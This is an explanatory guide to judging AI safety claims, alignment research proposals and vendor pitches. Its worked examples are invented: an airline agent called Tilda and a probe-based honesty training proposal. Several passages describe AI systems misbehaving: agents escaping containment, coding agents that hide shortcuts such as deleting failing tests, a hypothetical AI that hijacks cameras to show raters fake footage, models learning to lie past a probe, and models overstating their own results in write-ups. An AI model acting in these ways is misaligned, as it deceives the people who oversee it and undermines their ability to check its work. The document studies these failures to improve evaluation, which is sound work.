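Liability for false assurances does much more good than harm if companies still have to report their failures. Customers lose nothing of value when liability leads a developer to delete an unsupported claim such as "Our sandboxes are secure", but they lose some of the best evidence available if the developer stops publishing how often its agents escaped.

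US securities law only partly requires AI developers to disclose when their models escape containment. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, meaning silence that doesn't make any other statement misleading. A company with no other duty to disclose escapes is therefore often safer saying nothing about containment than saying something incomplete.

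SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to publish a framework and report certain incidents to the state. But the companies write the frameworks themselves, and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that promises to assess loss of control and forgets can face a penalty, but it may not if its promise was vaguer. The reporting duty also has gaps, because a loss of control counts as a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack that only steals data might not qualify unless it met another part of the definition.

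Aviation offers one way to reduce the conflict. US pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal. A similar rule for AI could waive penalties for an agent's escape if the developer reports it promptly, but leave the developer fully liable if it goes on telling customers that its agents can't get out.

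## How can an alignment research proposal be judged before the work is done?

Before the work is done, a reader can check whether a proposal's reasoning is explicit enough to be proven wrong. The proposal should name the failure it addresses, explain how the method would prevent it, say why results from small or artificial settings should hold for the systems that matter, and describe a result that would make the researchers stop. Predicting which proposals will succeed is much harder, and experienced reviewers often disagree about it.

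### What a proposal should make explicit

Suppose a team asks for $400,000 to make coding agents admit their shortcuts, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug. After each task the agent reports any shortcuts it took, and an automated checker searches its work for them. Training rewards the agent when its report matches what the checker found.

| What to state | In this proposal |
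|---|---|
| The failure | Coding agents take shortcuts and hide them from users |
| The mechanism | Training rewards agents for admitting the shortcuts that the checker finds |
| The carry-over assumption | An agent that admits shortcuts the checker can find will also admit those it can't |
| The stopping result | On 500 tasks with shortcuts that the checker misses but the team knows about, the trained agent admits no more than the untrained one |

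The carry-over assumption, that results from the experiments will hold in real work, matters most here. The team plants the shortcuts in its experiments, so it can build a checker that finds them all, but agents in real work take shortcuts that nobody planted. If the assumption is false, every planned experiment could succeed and users would still get reports that leave out the worst shortcuts.

The stopping result serves the same purpose as the refuting result in a testable claim, and it is more useful if it can arrive early. A failure on those 500 tasks might cost the funder $60,000 if the team runs them in the third month, but it would cost the full $400,000 if the team runs them at the end.

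### Searching for a counterexample

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, looks for proposals that would work even if the facts about neural networks turn out to be unfavourable. In *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), he describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might produce an aligned AI and thinking of a plausible story in which that algorithm produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rules the algorithm out if he finds one such story, or one in which the algorithm can't compete with less safe alternatives.

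Christiano's first example is training on human feedback. The AI predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans that lead to highly rated ones. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and show people fake footage, which they rate above any real outcome.

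One response is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would miss. But the AI may have learned about events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer, through a process too complex to break into pieces for the assistants. In that case, the raters still can't tell that someone has hacked the cameras.

A third approach searches only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. Adding facts at the level people care about would complicate this model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. This story turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But a version with a less detailed, still alien model was still possible, so Christiano went back to improving the algorithm.

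In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling a failure story has to be. Christiano replied that a story is plausible until proven implausible, "so I have a pretty low bar." Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a method won't work in practice. Human feedback fails it immediately, yet developers have used it to train most of the leading chat models. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that passes the test at 25–50%, and thought empirical work should go on in parallel.

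The method takes little effort, though, and it quickly improves the proposal about coding agents. In the first failure story, the agent learns to admit only what the checker would find. This agent earns the same reward during training as an honest one, so the training doesn't favour honesty.

The team could respond by having an expert audit a random 1% of tasks after the agent has reported. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for admitting a shortcut and 500 for getting caught hiding one. If only the expert would find the shortcut, hiding it loses the agent an average of 0.01 × 500 = 5 points, so the agent still does better by hiding it. Auditing 3% of tasks raises the average loss to 15 points, which removes the incentive to hide it.

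A third story is harder to fix. Some shortcuts, such as a subtle statistical error, would get past an expert who had an hour to look. If an agent can predict which ones the expert would miss, it would hide only those. The team could improve the proposal by narrowing its claim to shortcuts that an expert can find in an hour, or by testing whether today's agents can make that prediction.

### Training stories

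Evan Hubinger proposed another method in *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021). He asks for a "training story" with two parts. The training goal describes how the finished model should work inside, and the training rationale explains why the training would produce that kind of model instead of another.

"The model gives honest answers" describes a behaviour that could have more than one cause. One model might give honest answers because it reports what it believes, and another because it predicts what the evaluators will accept. The two behave identically as long as the evaluators make no mistakes, so a proposal needs to specify which model it aims to produce and why training would produce that one rather than the other.

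Hubinger then asks four questions:

| | Is it safe? | Can it compete? |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Would a model that works this way be aligned? | Would it be capable enough for people to use it instead of a less safe one? |
| Training rationale | Would the training really produce such a model? | Is the training practical? |

A proposal can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A model that only ever quotes an encyclopedia might be safe and easy to train, but few people would choose it over a real assistant. Hubinger also recommends a sensitivity analysis, which means working out what would happen if each part of the story turned out to be wrong. It is much better for a method to fail by producing a useless model than a deceptive one.

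Researchers know little about why training produces one internal mechanism and not another, so many honest training stories will have a gap in the rationale. But even "train it and see whether it behaves" relies on an unstated story, which is that good behaviour during the test comes from something that will last. Writing the story down lets a funder see the gap and ask whether the project would help to fill it.

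### Does the plan meet the hard part?

A proposal can be sound and still fail to address the main problem. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined whether a series of plans addressed it. For Soares, the main problem is a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not.

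One plan was to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares agreed that truthfulness would be useful but objected that the plan didn't include a way to make AIs truthful, or to keep them truthful after their abilities had grown. In Soares's view, nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI pursuing even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible.

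The test measures how much of the alignment problem a plan would solve if it succeeded, not how likely it is to succeed. Although Soares doubted the central hypothesis of John Wentworth's work on whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, he praised the work because success would solve a big part of the problem. He also endorsed more work on understanding models' internals, but thought that most of it aimed too low.

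Most of the conversations in the post are imaginary, and Soares warned that they might misrepresent people, but the exchange with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman is real. They had built a test for image classifiers in which facial expressions always matched words written on the images during training. The classifier then saw images where the two conflicted, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, and had to detect that its training labels could have referred to either feature. Gorman argued that researchers need to scale the alignment problem down to something they can study now. Soares thought the work was worth doing but saw little connection between it and controlling a very capable AI.

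They disagreed about a carry-over assumption, and neither side had an experiment that could settle it. Soares's own premise is also hard to test. He says this view of the problem doesn't predict much more advance evidence than researchers already have, so a sceptic can't expect ordinary results to confirm or refute it soon. Someone who doubts the sharp left turn has little reason to reject a plan because it ignores that possibility.

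Funders who don't accept Soares's answer can still ask which part of the problem would remain if everything in the proposal worked. For the coding agents, it would be the shortcuts that experts can't find. If those are the funder's main worry, the project may be good research but not what the funder wants to pay for.

### Can early research meet these demands?

Many researchers would reply that these questions suit mature fields. *AI Risk Intro 2* describes alignment as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers haven't yet agreed on what they are studying or how to approach it. A researcher with a promising hunch may not know the mechanism behind it, and may invent one if a funder insists.

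Christiano points out that early theorists of cryptography worked by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. Precise definitions of security came later and grew partly out of that work. A reviewer who demanded the definitions first could have rejected research that helped produce them.

This is a good argument against demanding proof that a method will work, but a weaker one against demanding that researchers say what they don't know. An exploratory proposal can state, "We don't know why this happens, and we'll spend three months and $20,000 finding out whether it happens in more than one model." That specifies what result would end the project without claiming to know the mechanism. Funders should also demand more when the budget or the claim is larger. A researcher who asks for $10 million, or who promises that the work will make future models safe, should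 give a much fuller argument. Even a large funder can change its mind partway through, as ARIA did with Safeguarded AI.

### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment*, by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, announced a new OpenAI team whose goal was to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. Unlike the four-year goal, which honest researchers could fail to achieve, the computing pledge was about the company's own conduct.

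The announcement was fairly explicit as a proposal. The failure to be addressed was that people can't reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. The proposed mechanism was to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, then run many copies of it to work on aligning stronger systems. This carries over to superintelligence only if people can check that the first automated researcher is aligned, and if its work holds for systems more capable than it is. The team planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods could detect them.

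OpenAI's announcement said that a solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. That standard is vague, but it is better than letting OpenAI declare the problem solved. The announcement didn't name a result that would end the programme.

The team published its first major result in December 2023. It trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 still showed much of the ability that its supervisor lacked. The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and the researchers presented it as a starting point.

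Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The four-year deadline falls in July 2027, so it is too early to say that the aim has failed, but the original team can no longer meet it. Leike has since pursued the idea at Anthropic, where he is one of the researchers behind its 2026 work on an automated alignment researcher.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the pledged 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. The report relied on unnamed sources, but Leike had said publicly when he left that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

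The wording also made the pledge hard to check. OpenAI didn't say how much computing power it had secured, or how it would spread the 20% over the four years. The 20% was a share of what the company had in 2023. If its computing power later grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2% of the new total. Many people probably heard "20% of OpenAI's computing power" and imagined something much larger. A funder or employee offered a pledge like this should ask for an amount, a schedule and someone outside the team who will report whether the computing power arrived.

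### How well can experts pick the best proposals?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They first had to find out how often the researchers agreed with one another. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers independently scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

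Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion didn't help in general. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons.

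Reviewers' judgments can be useful even when agreement between them is low. If two reviewers independently pick the better proposal with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% would fit reviewers who are right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote of nine such reviewers would be right about 78% of the time. These figures hold only if one proposal really is better and reviewers don't share the same mistakes. But 53% is close enough to 50% that the reviewers may have been guessing.

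Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
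| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Clearer writing might prevent the misreadings and confusion behind nearly a quarter of the disagreements. Stating the carry-over assumption would help with the largest category, because reviewers could see which prediction they disagreed about. It wouldn't help where reviewers want different things from research.

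For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that human researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

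The 60% and 77% figures also come from different conditions, so the gap between them isn't a simple comparison of models with people. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models hadn't. One of the researchers accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, much less than a funder would normally want.

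Models may also have failed because they tended to favour the proposal that best answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that. A funder might be able to fix this by removing the question. When Baig and colleagues did so, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. But funders still have little evidence that an AI model's ranking of applications would match an expert's.

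Reviewers in fields other than AI safety also disagree about proposals. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, using a close copy of the agency's process. They found essentially no agreement about quality, and the result depended more on who reviewed an application than on what was in it. All 25 had eventually won funding, though, so the study shows only that reviewers struggle to rank good applications. They may still be able to reject bad ones.

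### Good ideas that don't survive the work

Reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. Si and colleagues tested reviewers' judgements of ideas for research on language models. In 2024 they found that expert reviewers rated ideas from an AI model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from one of these two sources. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

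Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Reviewers of the original proposals had evidently missed problems that became clear once someone did the work.

The ideas came from a model that is now old, and 43 projects in one field is a small sample. Newer studies suggest that models still have weaknesses, but in different parts of the work. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers later published. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions, but matched their concrete approaches far less well. Researchers don't always publish the best ideas, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research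 My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly didn't choose better questions.

When reviewers can't tell which ideas will work, a funder can pay for small tests first. Instead of giving one team $400,000, it could give eight teams $20,000 each to run the experiment most likely to show that their project will fail, and keep the other $240,000 for the projects that pass. This is useful only if a cheap experiment could show that a project will fail, which is another reason to ask applicants what early result would make them stop.

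### When the results can be measured

AI does much better on research problems that come with a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Public benchmarks already measured all ten. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

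Chen and colleagues also tested the carry-over assumption. The improvements held on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Running these tests is much better than reporting only the scores the agents were trying to raise. But the largest commercial models are still much larger than the ones tested, and the results don't show that the methods would work on a failure nobody can measure.

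*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found something similar for general AI research. The benchmark gives a model a problem and lets it design experiments, which a separate coding agent runs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task. But the model did not choose the problem or the score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls tasks of this kind "number-go-up tasks" and notes that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

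A score also protects readers from a flattering write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which Epoch AI could tell because it had the human method's gain to compare them with. A funder reading about "promising preliminary results" in a proposal usually has no such comparison.

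Funders should ask for the code and raw results behind any preliminary finding, and rerun at least one experiment themselves, because having an AI review the write-up is not enough. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the automated reviewer it studied can't be trusted on its own, and that reviewers who also examined the material behind the papers found more failures.

### Breakthroughs written with chatbots

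By 2025, LessWrong was receiving many posts from people who believed they had made a major discovery with a chatbot's help, often about alignment or consciousness. Two posts that year tried to warn them. In *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, JustisMills explained that chatbots tend to go along with their users, so hours of encouragement from one are little evidence that an idea is good. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax added that many more people had fooled themselves this way than had made real breakthroughs.

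A chatbot's encouragement is weak evidence that an idea is sound. For example, if a chatbot praises 90% of sound ideas and 80% of unsound ones, its praise multiplies the odds that an idea is sound by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If 1 in 1,000 such ideas is sound, praise raises the chance to only about 1.1 in 1,000.

AI involvement is a poor reason to dismiss a result. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and mathematicians can check the disproof line by line. But a document announcing "a unified framework for recursive alignment" may contain nothing to check.

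The two posts recommend checks that take little effort. The author should explain the idea in their own words, without the chatbot; if they can't, they don't yet understand their claim. They should give the work to a different strong model, in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and ask for a critical assessment. If the idea survives, they should turn it into a falsifiable hypothesis and write down the result they expect before running the experiment. A funder can ask for the prediction and the result, and doesn't need to read the chatbot's praise.

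## How do these tests apply to a sample pitch and a sample proposal?

When you check a pitch or proposal one claim at a time, you usually have to cut or narrow some claims but can keep others. The pitch and proposal below are invented, as are the companies in them. Each includes some claims that hold up as written, some that need narrowing, and some that contain nothing to check.

The procedure has six steps:

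1. Restate the claim in plain words.
2. Classify it as a claim about behaviour, absence or comparison, a guarantee, or a promise. If it is only praise, drop it.
3. Name a result that would refute it.
4. Compare the evidence with the wording.
5. Ask who produced the evidence.
6. Write the strongest version that the evidence supports.

Writing down what would refute the claim before looking at the chart lets a reader check whether the chart is relevant to it. People who look at the chart first tend to interpret the claim as whatever the chart shows.

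### The pitch

> **Invented pitch.** Meet Tilda, the airline customer-service agent that's aligned by design. Tilda is 99.9% safe. It broke a safety rule only twice in 2,000 test conversations. It's independently audited. Your payment system will reject any single refund above $200 unless a member of your staff approves it. Your customers will love Tilda!

The company attaches a technical appendix describing how it tested Tilda on 400 tasks, five times each, with simulated customers. Another AI model checked whether Tilda broke any of four rules, such as confirming a customer's identity and refunding the right amount.

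"Aligned by design" could mean that the company trained Tilda to care about customers, or only that it wrote some rules into Tilda's instructions. Since the phrase fits both, nobody can classify the claim or name a result that would refute it. The phrase also doesn't specify a setting. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that most safety questions make sense only in a particular context. For example, a model that writes an urgent email about a deadline has no information showing whether the link in it will lead to a project file or a hacker's website. Similarly, Tilda has no way to check whether the person asking for a passenger's flight time is her daughter or her stalker.

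A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, points out that some safety measures belong in the model. So "by design" could refer to a real safety measure in the model, but the company would have to name it. The appendix supports only the claim "We instruct Tilda to follow four rules."

"99.9% safe" presumably means that Tilda breaks a rule in about 1 conversation in 1,000, which is a claim about behaviour. If so, a second test of 2,000 conversations would produce six or more violations only about 2% of the time, so six would be strong evidence against the claim. The company's two violations match the claimed rate exactly, but they also fit a true rate as high as about 1 in 300. (With two failures, the 95% limit is about 6.3/n instead of 3/n.) The limit should be a little higher because the 2,000 conversations cover only 400 tasks.

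The percentage might not even be a share of conversations. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents against four similar rules. To score an agent, they multiplied the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracted the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one 1. An agent that broke a rule in 0.4% of conversations, always in a minor way, would score 99.9%, and so would one that broke a rule in 0.1% of conversations, always seriously. The difference between these two agents might matter a lot to an airline.

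Tilda's test is fairly large compared with that of Rabanser and colleagues, who ran each of 15 models five times on 26 customer-service tasks. Even a clean record on all 130 of a model's runs would support only a claim that its failure rate is below 2.3%. The researchers used 26 tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24 of the original 50, so a buyer should ask whether anyone has checked Tilda's tasks. Neither they nor Tilda's maker tested deliberate attacks, though some real customers will try to get refunds they aren't owed.

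The company chose the tasks, the simulated customers and the AI judge, so the strongest claim it can support is "In our own tests with simulated customers, Tilda broke a rule in 2 of 2,000 conversations."

"Independently audited" suggests that an outsider examined Tilda's behaviour and was satisfied. An audit report about something else would refute that. The appendix contains a certificate from Northgate Assurance, which spent two weeks examining how the company stores customer records. That audit is useful, but Northgate never tested Tilda, so the company can say only that Northgate audited its record storage.

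The refund limit is a guarantee, so a single larger refund made without approval would refute it. The appendix includes the payment rule and a log of 500 attempts to exceed the limit, all of which failed. This evidence also comes from the company, but the airline can repeat the test on its own payment system in a few minutes. The limit doesn't depend on Tilda's goals or on whether it recognises a test, so this claim can stay as it is. But the limit covers only single refunds, so a fraudster who talked Tilda into ten refunds of $199 would get $1,990.

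The last sentence is praise. The revised pitch reads:

> **Revised pitch.** Tilda answers airline customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. We instruct it to follow four safety rules. In our own tests with simulated customers, it broke a rule in 2 of 2,000 conversations, according to an AI judge. The true rate could be as high as about 1 in 300, and we haven't tested customers who try to cheat. Northgate Assurance has audited how we store customer records, but not how Tilda behaves. Your payment system will reject any single refund above $200 unless a member of your staff approves it.

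This is a worse advertisement, but an airline can plan with it. One that has 60,000 conversations a year should be ready for up to 200 violations. The three questions most worth sending to the company are:

1. What did Tilda do in the two conversations where it broke a rule?
2. Can the payment system also limit the total that one customer receives?
3. Has anyone outside your company tried to trick Tilda into breaking the rules, and may we read their report?

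"What do you mean by 'aligned'?" isn't on the list because the answer probably wouldn't change what the airline does.

### The proposal

> **Invented proposal.** Candour Training solves deception in language models. We train a probe to detect lying from a model's internal activity, then reward the model when the probe finds none. In a pilot with one small open model, lies on 500 questions fell from 31% to 4%, and true answers rose from 60% to 71%. The method will work on models of any size. In month two, we will test the trained model on 500 questions about new topics, and we will stop if it lies on more than 20% of them. We request $150,000 for six months.

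The applicants count a false answer as a lie if the model gives the right answer when it has no reason to lie.

| Claim, restated | Kind | What would refute it | Strongest version supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models never deceive anyone | Absence | One deceptive act by a trained model | The method reduced one kind of lying in one small model |
| Lies fell from 31% to 4% in the pilot | Comparison | A rerun that finds no such fall | The claim as written |
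| The method will work on models of any size | Promise about research | A larger model that lies as often after the training | None, because nobody has tried a larger model |
| The team will stop if the trained model lies on more than 20% of new questions | Promise about conduct | The team carries on regardless | The claim as written |

The applicants produced all the evidence themselves. This matters less than it did for the pitch, because the model and the questions are public and a funder could rerun the pilot in an afternoon.

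A fall from 155 lies to 20 is far too large to be chance. But lies fell by 27 percentage points, while true answers rose by only 11. The other 16 points must be replies that were neither true nor false, such as "I don't know". More than half of the improvement therefore came from the model not answering questions it could answer. If it said "I don't know" when it did know, it was still deceiving the user, but the applicants didn't count this as a lie.

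The probe is another weak point. Rewarding a model for a clean reading may teach it to lie in ways the probe can't detect. Something similar happened in the small training run described in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, where an accidental penalty on written reasoning led a model to mention a smaller share of its shortcuts. The pilot result doesn't depend on the probe, since the applicants counted lies in the answers, but it leaves out other kinds of deception, such as misleading people with true statements.

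The stopping rule is the best part of the proposal. A funder can enforce it by holding back most of the money until the team passes the test.

> **Revised proposal.** Candour Training rewards a language model when a probe of its internal activity finds no sign of lying. In a pilot with one small open model and 500 questions, lies fell from 31% to 4% of answers, but non-answers rose from 9% to 25%. We don't know whether the model became more honest or learned to avoid the questions, or whether the method works on larger models. In month two, we will test the trained model on 500 questions about new topics. We will stop if it lies on more than 20% of them, counting false claims of ignorance as lies. We request $50,000 for this stage, and $100,000 to try larger models if it succeeds.

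The funder should ask:

1. In the 20 cases where the trained model still lied, did the probe notice?
2. How far do lies fall if you reward true answers directly, without the probe?
3. How often did the trained model say it didn't know something that it did know?

### Earlier checklists

Buyers of encryption software faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Strong and weak programs both turn a message into gibberish, so customers couldn't tell from the output which kind they had. *Snake Oil Warning Signs* (Curtin, 1998), a guide for people who aren't cryptographers, describes eleven signs of a bad product. The security newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 1999) lists nine, many of them the same.

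Some of their advice fits AI products well. Schneier recommends that customers who hear about an outside review ask for the reviewers' names and a copy of the review, which would have exposed the problem with Tilda's audit immediately. Curtin observes that companies sometimes have serious reasons for calling a product "unbreakable", but that these usually depend on a narrow definition of "break". Buyers should find out what the definition covers and whether the rest of the system is secure enough. They should ask the same questions about Tilda's refund limit.

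Other signs are useful for judging finished products but misleading for early research:

| Warning sign | In a product pitch | In early research |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute words such as "unbreakable" or "solves" | Strong | Strong |
| Unnamed reviewers | Strong | Strong if the applicant claims a review, but there may not have been one yet |
| A secret method | Strong, though some safety tests have to stay secret | Strong, since a funder can read it in confidence |
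| Undefined jargon | Strong | Strong, but new ideas may need new terms |
| A completely new approach | Strong | Weak, since research is supposed to be new |
| No references to earlier work | Strong | Misleading if there isn't any |

Ralph Merkle's early work on public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, had the last two signs. In *Public-Key Cryptography*, Merkle recalls proposing it in 1974 as an undergraduate project at Berkeley, which the lecturer rejected. When Merkle submitted a paper to a leading computing journal the next year, an anonymous expert wrote that it was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". The editor, Graham (1975), turned it down and was also bothered that it cited no earlier research, though none existed. The journal published the paper after a delay of almost three years, and by then others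 had published on the subject.

Curtin sees nothing wrong with inventing ciphers or building products, but thinks it foolish to do both at once. Schneier makes a similar point by imagining a doctor who treats an infection with tortilla-chip powder instead of antibiotics because it "might work". A funder could reasonably pay for a trial of the powder, but a patient should ask for the antibiotics. Likewise, Candour Training's novelty is no reason to refuse a grant, but it would be a good reason not to use the method in a medical chatbot next month.

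A claim can also fail without showing any of the warning signs. HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, had a published design and had reached the third round of a US government selection process. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the company's researchers had used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakened the scheme. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

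*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security using tools cryptographers already knew well. Halving 128 bits, for example, would cut an attacker's work from about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>. The experts who examined HAWK had missed this, so open review is good evidence but not proof. Their mistake did little harm because nobody had deployed HAWK yet. This strongly supports Curtin and Schneier's advice to let experts study new cryptography for years before relying on it.

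Tilda's "99.9%" is reported without uncertainty. This is one of the problems listed in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, which the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor based on more than 50 news articles. Another is leaving limitations until the end. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) criticises companies that claim to judge job applicants from thirty-second videos but have released no verifiable evidence that their products work.

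They also recommend comparing AI with something simpler. Narayanan's *How to recognize AI snake oil* cites a commercial tool that used 137 facts about a defendant to predict reoffending and was right 65% of the time. A formula that used only age and number of previous offences was right 67% of the time. An airline could likewise ask how often its human staff issue wrong refunds, and the second question about Candour Training is a request for a similar comparison.

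But the label itself is not an argument against Tilda. Narayanan mainly criticises AI that predicts what people will do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines*, reports that Narayanan thinks this criticism largely doesn't apply to generative AI.

Checklists are quicker than the six steps, so they are best for deciding what to read first. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, Aaronson explains that reading every paper that claims a breakthrough would leave no time for anything else. One of the signs is that the paper wasn't written in TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics. Two pioneers of quantum computing, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, were known exceptions, and a commenter soon added a third. Aaronson accepts that a paper can fail the tests and be right, or pass them and be wrong, so somebody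 still has to read it.

### The cost of being wrong

A buyer can make two mistakes, accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Suppose an airline is deciding whether to rely on the claim that Tilda breaks a rule in fewer than 1 in 300 conversations. The invented costs below depend on what it lets Tilda do:

| Tilda's job | Cost of accepting a false claim | Cost of rejecting a true claim | Accept if the chance that it's true is above |
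|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies for staff to approve | $20,000 | $80,000 | 20% |
| Replies to customers and issues refunds up to $200 | $240,000 | $160,000 | 60% |
| Replies to customers and issues refunds of any size | $3.8 million | $200,000 | 95% |

The last column is A/(A + R), where A is the loss from accepting a false claim and R is the loss from rejecting a true one. If the claim has probability p of being true, the expected loss is (1 − p)A from accepting it and pR from rejecting it, so accepting is better when p is above A/(A + R). An airline that thought the claim had a 70% chance of being true should accept it for the first two jobs and reject it for the third. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend requiring more reliability from agents that have more autonomy. They note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when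 it works alone.

The airline could run another test before deciding. If the test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, a pass would raise the airline's confidence in the claim from 70% to 95.5%, and a fail would lower it to 20.6%.

For the first job, the trial is worthless because the airline should accept the claim even after a fail. For the second, the trial would cut the expected cost of a mistake from $72,000 to $18,400, so it is worth running if it costs less than $53,600. For the third, a pass only just clears the 95% threshold, and the trial is worth no more than $12,000. The airline would need a more accurate test before giving Tilda that much power.

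Some claims are so easy to check that there is little point in studying the warning signs. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that AI models are better at producing results that look real but mislead than at producing real ones. But anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code, which broke a weakened version of the scheme in a few hours. Anthropic also announced a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. That attack would take about 2<sup>89</sup> operations, so nobody can run it and experts have to check the analysis instead. The Candour Training pilot is more like the HAWK attack, because it is easy to check directly.

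A funder's threshold can be much lower than a buyer's. If the first stage of Candour Training costs $50,000 and rejecting a method that works would lose $950,000 in benefits, the funder should pay for that stage if the chance of success is above 5%. Paying for it doesn't mean the funder believes the method works, so the applicants shouldn't cite the grant as evidence that it does.

### Claims we don't like

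Readers can reasonably demand more evidence when a mistake would have worse consequences, but not just because they dislike a claim. Suppose a manager at the airline worries that Tilda will replace colleagues. The manager dismisses the company's test because the customers were simulated, then forwards a screenshot of Tilda refunding a stranger's ticket and doesn't ask who made the screenshot. The objection to the test is fair, but the manager should apply the same six steps to the screenshot.

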